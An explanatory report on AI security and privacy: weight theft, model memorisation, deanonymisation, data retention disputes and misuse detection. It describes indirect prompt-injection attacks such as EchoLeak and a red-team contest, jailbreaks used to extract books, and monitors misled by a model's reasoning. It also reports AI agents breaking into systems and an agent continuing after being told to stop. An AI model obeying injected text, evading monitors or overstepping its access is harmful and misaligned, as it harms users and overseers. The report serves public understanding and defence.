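RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had shared the model's weights with approved researchers before they appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

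More recent intruders have reached stored secrets and private code. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets are usually passwords and keys, which could help a thief get closer to the weights. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a security test in which researchers from Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code. Code can reveal a company's methods, but obtaining it is not the same as obtaining the model.

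In June, the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Even if the group did, using the hosted model would not have given it the weights.

This short list of cases is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never learns about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks.

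### What governments contribute

On 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order on AI testing, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation. The NSA takes part through its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly called the AI Security Center.

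The memorandum lists the help that officials may offer:

- **Threat intelligence.** Agencies can tell a company which foreign groups are targeting it and how they work.
- **Joint testing.** Government specialists and company staff can attack the company's AI systems together to find weaknesses.
- **Staff vetting.** Officials can help to check employees, for example for undisclosed ties to a foreign government.
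- **Data centre security.** Agencies can help protect both the buildings and the computers inside them.
- **Research and technical support.** The government can share research that companies could not do alone, and give them the kind of support it gives defence contractors.

Some of this would be hard for a developer to get elsewhere, because even one with excellent security engineers cannot read a foreign intelligence service's messages. Staff vetting is particularly useful because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but it also gives the government more information about employees.

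Officials can choose which kinds of help to offer, and companies can refuse all of them. The deadline for the partnerships was 3 October, and the memorandum does not require a public report on them. The clearest public result of official work on the problem is the September advisory on distillation, which names companies, the models they copied and the methods they used. In December, Rosen was still calling for companies to have access to classified threat assessments, which suggests they were not getting all they needed.

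Level 5 would probably require much more government help. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, has proposed a national programme to reach it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that AI systems are becoming part of the country's defences and critical infrastructure, and that AI will make less capable attackers more dangerous.

### Does sharing a model make theft easier?

Each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. RAND includes less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft, and even at level 2 it recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. If, for example, five organisations each held a copy with an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10%. In practice, the organisations would not be equally secure, and the weakest could account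 for most of the risk.

A government agency is not necessarily a safer place for a copy of a model's weights. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. CAISI has little money to spend on security, although it can work with better-protected agencies. AISI took up to three days to notice its July incident. Staff were alerted by unusual data leaving its systems, which is also how they might detect someone copying weights.

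Officials can avoid holding a copy of a model's weights by testing it on the developer's servers, where the developer can log every request and cut off access. But the developer may then see the test questions. If these are classified, the developer learns what the government is worried about, and could train the model to do better on the test. A copy on the government's own computers would keep the questions secret, but officials would then have to protect the weights. CAISI's agreements allow testing on classified systems, and the August framework provides for high-security storage, so officials evidently expect to need their own copy for at least some tests.

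The military has another reason to want its own copies of models. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A contract could forbid this, but a copy on government computers would be a stronger guarantee. Trump also ordered agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models and data. If these exchanges include frontier models' weights, there will be more copies to protect.

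Besides model weights, a government may hold test results worth stealing, and the Congressional Research Service's warning about pooled data applies to them too. A list of jailbreaks that still work might fill a single page, so a limit on how fast data can leave would not protect it. A thief could use the list to get dangerous answers from the hosted model until the developer fixed the safeguards. Agencies could reduce this risk by deleting the details after the fix, but they would then have less evidence for checking whether the weakness had returned in a later model.

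## How can a model expose personal or official data?

A model can expose private information even if nobody steals its weights or breaks into its developer's servers. It may repeat text that it memorised in training, or work out who wrote an anonymous post. If it works as an agent, a stranger can use an email to trick it into sending out files it has access to. Staff can also expose a confidential document by pasting it into a public chatbot. Of these risks, identification from writing is probably growing fastest. In a December 2026 study, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote more than half of 15,000 anonymous reviews, using only the text of each review.

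Governments that buy these models protect the data they hold mostly through contracts and access controls. These protections can work well, but the residents whose data is involved can check very few of them.

### Text that a model has memorised

A language model learns general patterns by predicting the next token in its training text, but it can also memorize passages that appear often enough. Early studies extracted hundreds of exact training passages, some rare and sensitive, from models. Later work found that extraction is easier with larger models and with text that appears many times in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

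The largest recent extractions involve books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for about $120. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not the other two. These were the best results, and most attempts on other books still in copyright produced 10% of the text or less.

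Tests with famous novels are a poor guide to whether a model will reveal a benefits claimant's phone number, because copies of those novels are all over the internet. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested personal data directly, in 32 languages, on models whose training text is public. The researchers gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in that text. The largest model completed about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. Most of these successes were guesses from clues in the prompt, such as a person's name and employer, or a fax number one digit away from the phone number. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

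Short strings also make memorisation hard to prove. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training text with similar passages that it had never seen. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. It could not have memorised the new ones, so roughly 24% of the apparent memorisation was good prediction. This matters for personal data because a phone number is often no longer than ten tokens. Cooper and colleagues also found book passages that another model had memorised but would almost certainly not produce in any realistic number of attempts.

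Memorisation is therefore probably a small risk for someone whose details appeared online once, and a larger one for someone whose details are on hundreds of pages. But the evidence on personal data comes from older and much smaller models than today's, and larger models memorise more.

### Working out who wrote something

Models can also infer things that nobody wrote down. They can pick up demographic traits from word choice, phrasing and topics, as Staufer notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the race of US local officials with 90.4% accuracy from only a name and a city. This result is less impressive than it sounds because about 65% of the officials were white, and the model may have remembered some of these public figures.

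A model can work out who is behind an anonymous account, which is especially serious for someone hiding from a stalker. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each user. It correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The success rate would be lower for people who try to hide their identity, since they are harder to find than people who link to their real names. But the same agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

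By December, models could often do this without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no other samples of the author's writing. The reviews came from ICML, a machine-learning conference that had never revealed who wrote them, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

| Text given to Fable 5.2 | Share of authors named correctly |
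|---|---|
| Anonymous ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| The same kind of review, plus a public list of 3,672 reviewers | 76% |
| Recent Reddit comments | 31% |
| Reddit comments by people with over 500 posts in the past year | 69% |

For Reddit, a correct answer was a username, not a real name. Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. In repeated tests on 281 comments by users the model did not recognise at all, it reliably identified the author of about one comment. Most people have published far less than a machine-learning researcher, so they are much safer from this method, though not from an agent that can search the web.

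The model's confidence ratings make the method more dangerous. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. A stalker could run the method on thousands of posts and follow up only on the more confident answers.

Defences are weak. Deleting old posts does not remove them from the weights of existing models, and rewriting a text with AI helps only partly. Models rarely refuse these requests, but developers could train them to. That would help for now, because the one open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named only 5.4% of the ICML reviewers, but it would help less once open-weight models catch up.

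A user might instead try to hide from the developer by going through a company that passes prompts on to the model without names or internet addresses. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could match such prompts to its older records of named customers. The developer could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75% of coding agent users and up to about 10% of ordinary chat users. Tools that rewrite prompts to disguise the author made almost no difference.

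The coding result comes from only about 30 people. The chat result is also weaker than it looks, because Pham and colleagues let the method wrongly match up to 10% of people who were not in the records. If equal numbers of chat users were in and out of the records, at least half of the matches could be wrong. A developer could not safely accuse anyone based on such a match, but a government that removes employees' names from prompts still should not assume the prompts are anonymous.

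### Instructions hidden in an email

An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers. If that text contains instructions, the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, a single crafted email could make Copilot disclose data to an outsider who had no account. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that attackers had used it.

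According to the programmer Simon Willison, a system can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out (Willison, 2025). An AI assistant in a benefits office could easily meet all three conditions, since it might open claimants' files, read letters from the public and send email. The office could reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve every message to an outside address, although staff who approve hundreds a day may stop reading them.

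British and American government testers helped to measure how often such attacks work by joining Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

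The contest covered many kinds of harm besides leaks, and the attackers' job was easier than usual because they could see the agent's earlier conversation, which a stranger sending an email normally can't. Even so, at a success rate of 0.5%, someone who sent a thousand different emails might expect about five to work.

The models in that study are now old, but Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include stealing private data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and both governments the full set. This is one of the clearer benefits of working together, because a developer that sees only attacks on its own models may miss an attack that works on every developer's models.

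### Staff who paste in the wrong file

Users can expose confidential data to a chatbot without any attack. Samsung restricted its employees' use of chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. An official could make the same mistake by pasting in a confidential contract to get a quick summary.

What happens to the document depends on which account the official used. German explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026) that a commercial developer might use the document in later training or temporarily store it where the developer can see it. Under a government contract, the agency can forbid the training and limit the storage, but the contract does not apply if the official used a personal account.

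Banning public tools helps only if staff have an alternative. The US Defense Department launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and officials say more than a million people have signed on. It runs commercial models on secure servers, but as of April 2026 staff could use it only for unclassified work.

### A guarantee from mathematics

Most protections against memorisation depend on someone trying to extract data and failing. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one record can affect a model. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*:

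Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Suppose *D* includes the benefits claimant's letter and *D′* does not. The formula uses ε (epsilon) to limit how much her letter can raise the probability of any result, including a model that reveals her phone number. If ε is 0.1, her letter can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4, and if ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which protects her very little. The small number δ (delta) adds an allowance for rare failures. If a model trained without her letter had a one-in-a-million chance of producing her number, then with ε at 2 the letter could raise this to about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

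Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise at each step of training. The noise hides individual records, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn useful rare facts.

Google has used the method for small models that predict the next word on phone keyboards, and for VaultGemma, a general language model released in September 2025. VaultGemma has one billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and Google trained it with ε at 2 and δ at about one in ten billion. Google's tests found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but Google judged it only about as good as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A company competing to have the best model is unlikely to accept that loss of performance unless customers demand the method or the law requires it.

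The guarantee also applies to each record, which for VaultGemma is a stretch of 1,024 tokens, rather than to each person. If the claimant's phone number appeared in ten records, the effective ε would be 20, and the limit would be a factor of nearly 500 million. This may help explain an earlier finding, mentioned by Luo and colleagues, that models trained with differential privacy still leaked some personal data. The method also does not protect a letter that someone pastes into a prompt, or files that an agent can open.

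A developer can instead promise by contract not to train on an agency's documents. If it keeps that promise, the documents have no effect on the model, which is stronger protection than differential privacy gives at any ε above zero. But the agency has to trust the developer's staff and systems, and may never learn of a breach. If it does learn of one, it can sue or cancel the contract, but it cannot remove the information from the model. Differential privacy limits the damage however skilled the attacker is. It also requires some trust, though, because a customer who can't inspect the training has only the developer's word that it added the noise correctly.

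### What governments ask for when they buy AI

In the United States, a cloud service usually needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, before federal agencies can put their data on it. An assessor checks the service against a common set of security controls, such as encryption, access logs and plans for handling a break-in. Agencies can then reuse the results instead of repeating the assessment. FedRAMP was designed for cloud services in general, so although authorisation is good evidence that the servers are secure, it is weak evidence that a model will ignore an instruction hidden in an email.

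For more sensitive work, agencies use separate government clouds. German reports that Claude became available on the Defense Department's classified networks this way, through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon. The model runs on secure servers and looks things up in a private library of documents. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library about Iraq, so she cannot get the model to reveal reports on Chinese weapons, however she words the question. Many of these systems also erase the questions and answers after each session.

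Giving a model only the documents in an analyst's own library is a sensible design because the protection does not depend on the model's behaviour. The model can't leak a document it never received. It can still leak the ones in that library, and somebody has to keep the access lists up to date.

Contracts can limit what a developer does with government data. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to permanently bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. A contract can also set how long the developer keeps prompts, which affects the developer's ability to catch attackers.

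Federal agencies must also carry out a privacy impact assessment when they buy a system that handles information about identifiable people. They normally have to publish the assessment, which sets out what information they collect, why, and who can see it. These federal rules do not automatically apply to states, which have their own.

### Massachusetts and California

On 13 February 2026 Governor Maura Healey launched an assistant based on ChatGPT for the Massachusetts executive branch, which has nearly 40,000 employees. The state is introducing it in phases and has promised "a safe and secure environment that protects state data" (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, *Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026).

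By October, AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems during tests, and a local news site asked Massachusetts how it was protecting residents' data. Officials said the data was safe, but advocates had concerns, Smith reported in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (2026). State lawmakers were considering new laws on AI and privacy. The Massachusetts House had passed a bill in June to limit the data companies collect, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026).

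California chose a different supplier, Anthropic. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the partnership as Governor Gavin Newsom's latest step towards making the state a national testing ground for AI in government. The article appeared on 29 June, the day before the federal government lifted the last of its export controls on Anthropic's models.

A good argument for both deployments is that employees with an approved assistant have less reason to paste residents' letters into a personal account, and the state can negotiate terms that an individual employee can't. But a statewide assistant may also handle far more sensitive information than employees' personal accounts did. The risk would rise sharply if a state connected its assistant to inboxes and case files, because the assistant would then meet Willison's conditions.

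"Safe and secure" is too vague for a resident to check, but more specific assurances are easier.

| Assurance | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The service has passed a security review | FedRAMP's public list of authorised services | Most of the detailed findings |
| The developer does not train on the state's data | The contract, if the state publishes it or releases it on request | Whether the developer complies |
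| Employees see only the files they need | The written policy | Whether the access lists are right |
| Officials have assessed the privacy risks | The assessment, if they publish it | Risks that they left out |
| The assistant resists hidden instructions | Public test results for the same model | How the state has connected it to other systems |

Even the state would find it hard to verify the promise about training. It could add a few invented residents with made-up phone numbers to its files, and later check whether a new model could produce those numbers. If the model reliably did, but could not produce the numbers of similar invented people whom the state had kept out of its files, that would be strong evidence of a broken promise. If the model produced none of the planted numbers, the state would have learned very little, because models do not retain most of what appears only once in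 their training data.

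## Must developers keep and read users' data to catch attackers?

To catch an attacker who spreads the work over many requests, someone has to keep and compare those requests. Someone other than the developer can keep them, and software can do most of the reading. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering business customers a system in which the customer stores the records and software checks them. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and the system isn't available to people with personal accounts.

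### Attacks split across conversations

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question, so a classifier that checks one exchange at a time would probably let both through. Under zero data retention, the developer has discarded the first exchange before the second arrives.

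Stolen accounts cause a similar problem. A thief using a bank's login looks like the bank until somebody compares the thief's requests with the staff's usual ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a risk that involves no attacker, in which an agent carries on after its user has told it to stop. This may become apparent only over a long task.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", including thefts of business customers' credentials, but doesn't say how much of it came through accounts with zero data retention. That figure would show how much keeping records from those accounts would help catch attackers. Customers with zero retention are mostly established companies, so attackers probably use their accounts less often than other customers' accounts, but a stolen account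 that leaves no records would be very attractive to an attacker.

### Who keeps what, and for how long?

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. The rule now covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

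OpenAI keeps prompts and answers sent through its business interface, the API, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have zero data retention, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for a given customer and model after written notice. If it does, it stores the customer's data in one of the two ways listed in the table, private retention or safety retention.

| Business arrangement | What is kept | Who can read it |
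|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | Everything, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption for selected Fable customers | Nothing after processing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Activity data, which the customer can store in its own cloud account | The customer's staff |
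| OpenAI's zero data retention | Only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | OpenAI's reviewers |
| The same, with Private Safety Processing | Some exchanges, encrypted in the customer's storage for 30 days | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's private retention | Encrypted records on servers that OpenAI manages | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's safety retention | Exchanges flagged as possible violations | OpenAI's reviewers |

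In 2025, Google's terms for its paid Gemini API let the company keep prompts and answers for 55 days to detect abuse. The terms may have changed since.

None of the three companies trains on paying API customers' data by default. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission, and OpenAI has required customers to opt in since March 2023. Individuals get less protection. OpenAI has long trained on conversations from ChatGPT's personal plans unless the user opts out, and terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025 let it keep a consumer's chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them.

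### The dispute over Fable

Anthropic's June rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out. Customers could avoid the rule only by using an older model. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who works closely with Anthropic describing an "almost allergic reaction" among companies to having their data kept. Banks, hospitals and law firms had particular trouble because they work under strict rules about who may see certain records. Many would also have had to rewrite contracts and tell their customers that another company now held their data.

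In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that frontier developers could absorb their expertise. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said customers "essentially pay for intelligence twice," once in money and again in the knowledge they have to reveal. Both companies sell AI products to the same businesses, so they stood to gain from the warning, as did OpenAI. On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns without letting its staff read the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

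Anthropic relaxed the rule under customer pressure in early September, less than three months after imposing it. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, and offered selected customers zero data retention on Fable until the system was ready. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic makes most of its revenue from businesses.

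The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument that it needed 30 days of records to detect serious attacks, since it now accepted months without them for some of its largest customers. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic trusted those customers. It limited the exemption to their internal business applications, did not extend it to Mythos, and can withdraw it if somebody misuses the model.

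The concession did not end customers' concerns. In mid-September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work had started demanding new guarantees, using the models less or not using them at all. It named Palantir, the chip maker Nvidia and Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does a lot of government work. The firms worried that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property.

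OpenAI and Anthropic both replied that they do not train on business customers' data by default. They do collect metadata about how customers use their services. OpenAI says it uses this "to better understand how our services are used", and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

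These replies address only the worry about training. A developer that noticed thousands of customers using its model to review insurance claims could decide to sell a product for insurers without reading any of the claims. Retaining data for security makes little difference to this risk, since the developer can count requests without keeping them.

Some companies are now considering open-weight models, which they would have to secure themselves. No developer monitors how those models are used, so a retention rule that drives away enough customers could leave more AI use unmonitored.

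### What a good detector does to innocent users

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations with a model are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

The detector catches 99 of the 100 malicious conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, or about 1,000. So only 9% of the roughly 1,100 flagged conversations are malicious. If just ten of the million conversations had been malicious, that share would fall to about 1%.

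If staff read everything the detector flags, about ten of every eleven conversations they open will belong to innocent people. One of them might be a nurse asking about a poison, with a patient's details in the prompt. If the developer's software closes accounts automatically, up to 1,000 innocent users could lose access. A service with 100 million conversations and the same rates would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

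An innocent user's risk of a false alarm also grows with each conversation. If every conversation carried an independent 0.1% risk, someone who had 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^1000). In practice, the risk varies between users. Most people would probably never set off the detector, but the water company's engineer might do so every week.

A second check helps a lot. Suppose it clears 95% of the innocent conversations and 5% of the malicious ones. About 50 innocent conversations and 94 malicious ones remain, so 65% of the remaining conversations are malicious, but the developer misses five more attacks. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two AI systems trained in similar ways may make the same ones.

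A person who knows the customer's business is a good second check. Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Its regulated customers agreed, but wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees.

### Checking who the user is

A developer might need to read less of its users' data if it knew more about who they were. Anthropic already vets customers who want Mythos or reduced cyber safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to have someone verify their identity with a government-issued document before the organisation can use certain advanced models through the API.

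Identity checks help honest specialists like the water company's engineer, but they only show who opened an account, not who is using it now or what they will do with it. A disloyal employee would pass, and so would a thief with an employee's password. Resellers serving Chinese companies have already used false identities to open accounts. Identity checks make attacks more expensive and culprits easier to find, but the developer still has to monitor what approved users do.

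Identity checks also create new sensitive records. Copies of passports are worth stealing, and a security researcher living under a repressive government may not want an American company to store her name with her prompts.

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic's privacy policy changed after the June export control order and now permits the company to collect data on citizenship and nationality. The change does not show that Anthropic has asked users for their passports.

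Accurately identifying which users are foreign persons would be intrusive. An IP address shows a user's rough location but not their nationality. US export rules also don't count permanent residents or people granted asylum as foreign persons, so checking passports alone would misclassify them, and Anthropic would have to ask about immigration status. A leak of this information along with months of private conversations would be dangerous. Anthropic could reduce the danger by recording only whether each user was eligible and deleting the documents. That record would be enough to comply with an order like June's, but not with one that distinguished between countries.

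### Can software do the reading?

With automated review, people don't have to read most conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was developing features to keep users' data private, even from its own employees, while automated systems monitored for serious misuse. It planned to send human reviewers only the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or a potential massive cybersecurity incident.

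Private Safety Processing goes further, because OpenAI's staff do not see a customer's content even after a flag. They see the type and severity of the activity, and can act on that. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation to support an appeal. A wrongly flagged law firm might therefore have to choose between losing access and revealing a client's confidential information.

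The evidence is mixed on how well software reviews conversations. Anthropic's live monitors did well on the Mythos 5 incidents, but the model's reasoning misled the monitors that read the transcripts afterwards. An attacker could try to mislead such monitors on purpose, as government testers did to Anthropic's classifiers with their false notes.

### Logs that the customer keeps

Both developers now let the customer hold the records. OpenAI began introducing its version on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, from a consultancy that examined OpenAI's technical guide, explains how it works:

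1. A classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy. If the customer also manages an encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

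Under "zero data retention", conversations can now be stored for 30 days on someone else's premises. The selection in the first step may also be a weakness. If an attack is split into parts that each look harmless, the classifier may refer none of them and the sampling rule may miss some, leaving the system with little to compare.

Anthropic's version analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It entered public beta on 23 November, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026). The banks and other companies quoted in its launch material like it, which is unsurprising because they helped to design it.

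According to Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, also quotes his view that zero retention moves the work of investigation elsewhere but doesn't remove it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic's new system also leaves this work to the customer, which has to find staff to answer the alerts. A large bank already has a team for this, but a regional hospital may not, and attacks won't be stopped if nobody reads the alerts.

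The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen password. A front company would receive the warning about its own hackers, so the arrangement works badly in that case, though OpenAI could still act on the category and severity that it sees. Both companies also choose which customers are eligible, so they have to rely on vetting for some of the protection that reading customers' data used to provide.

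### Reading inside a sealed computer

When customers hold the logs, the developer's software still has to process the text, and customers have to trust that it won't pass anything on. Confidential computing could reduce the need for that trust by running the program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot see inside. Through remote attestation, the customer's computer can require cryptographic proof of exactly which program is running there before it sends any data. A developer could run its misuse detector in such an area and have it output only an alert.

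Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that this gives stronger guarantees than a written policy because outsiders can audit them. But in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the program, so somebody has to check the new version before customers can rely on the proof. Attestation also confirms only which program is running, not whether it is good at detecting attackers.

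Some designs offer so much privacy that detection becomes nearly impossible. OpenPCC, a standard described in an announcement published by the Cloud Security Alliance, aims to hide prompts and answers from everyone involved in running the model and to keep users anonymous. That would protect the benefits claimant very well, but it would also prevent a developer from seeing that the two questions in a split attack came from the same person.

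### Looking at crowds instead of people

A developer can also study usage in bulk. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which Claude summarises each conversation without personal details and groups similar summaries together. Analysts see descriptions of the groups, and Clio hides any group below a minimum size. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines.

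Clio is good at finding abuse that many accounts repeat, such as spam or the mass copying of a model's answers. It is poorly suited to finding a single careful intruder, because it protects privacy by hiding small groups of conversations. In a million conversations, 100 malicious ones on different subjects would probably not form a group large enough to appear.

### Deleting records sooner, and a court that said no

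Keeping records for a short time is the simplest compromise. If the developer had deleted the claimant's letter 30 days after the benefits officer pasted it in, the intruder who broke in a year later would not have found it. A 30-day limit cuts the amount an intruder can take at any one time by more than 90% compared with keeping records for a year.

Deleting records after 30 days also limits what the developer can notice. Criminals used one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks, so the records of that misuse would all still exist when it ended. One of Alibaba's alleged copying campaigns against Claude lasted 45 days, so by its end the records from the first two weeks would be gone, unless the activity had already been flagged.

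However, a developer cannot guarantee when data will be deleted. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". That exception applied to most of its users for more than four months, until the duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025.

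The users had done nothing wrong and were not parties to the case. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. Customer-held logs give weaker protection than zero data retention, because a court can send its order to the customer, which then has up to 30 days of conversations it might not otherwise have kept.

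## Does working with AI developers give the state more power over people's data?

Working with AI developers can give the state more power over people's data, mainly because a capable model lets officials search and combine records they already hold or can buy but never had the staff to read. US law restricts how the government collects data more tightly than how it uses the data afterwards. Anthropic tried to restrict part of that use through a contract term, and the Pentagon excluded the company from military work. The state also gets data from developers. Police can get a warrant for someone's chats, and companies report some users without one.

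### Reading what nobody had time to read

Suppose an agency holds ten million pages of travel records, benefit claims and online posts. At a minute a page, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to read them. At 500 tokens a page and $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $5,000. An official could then ask who attended a certain protest and visited a certain clinic in the same month, without collecting any new data.

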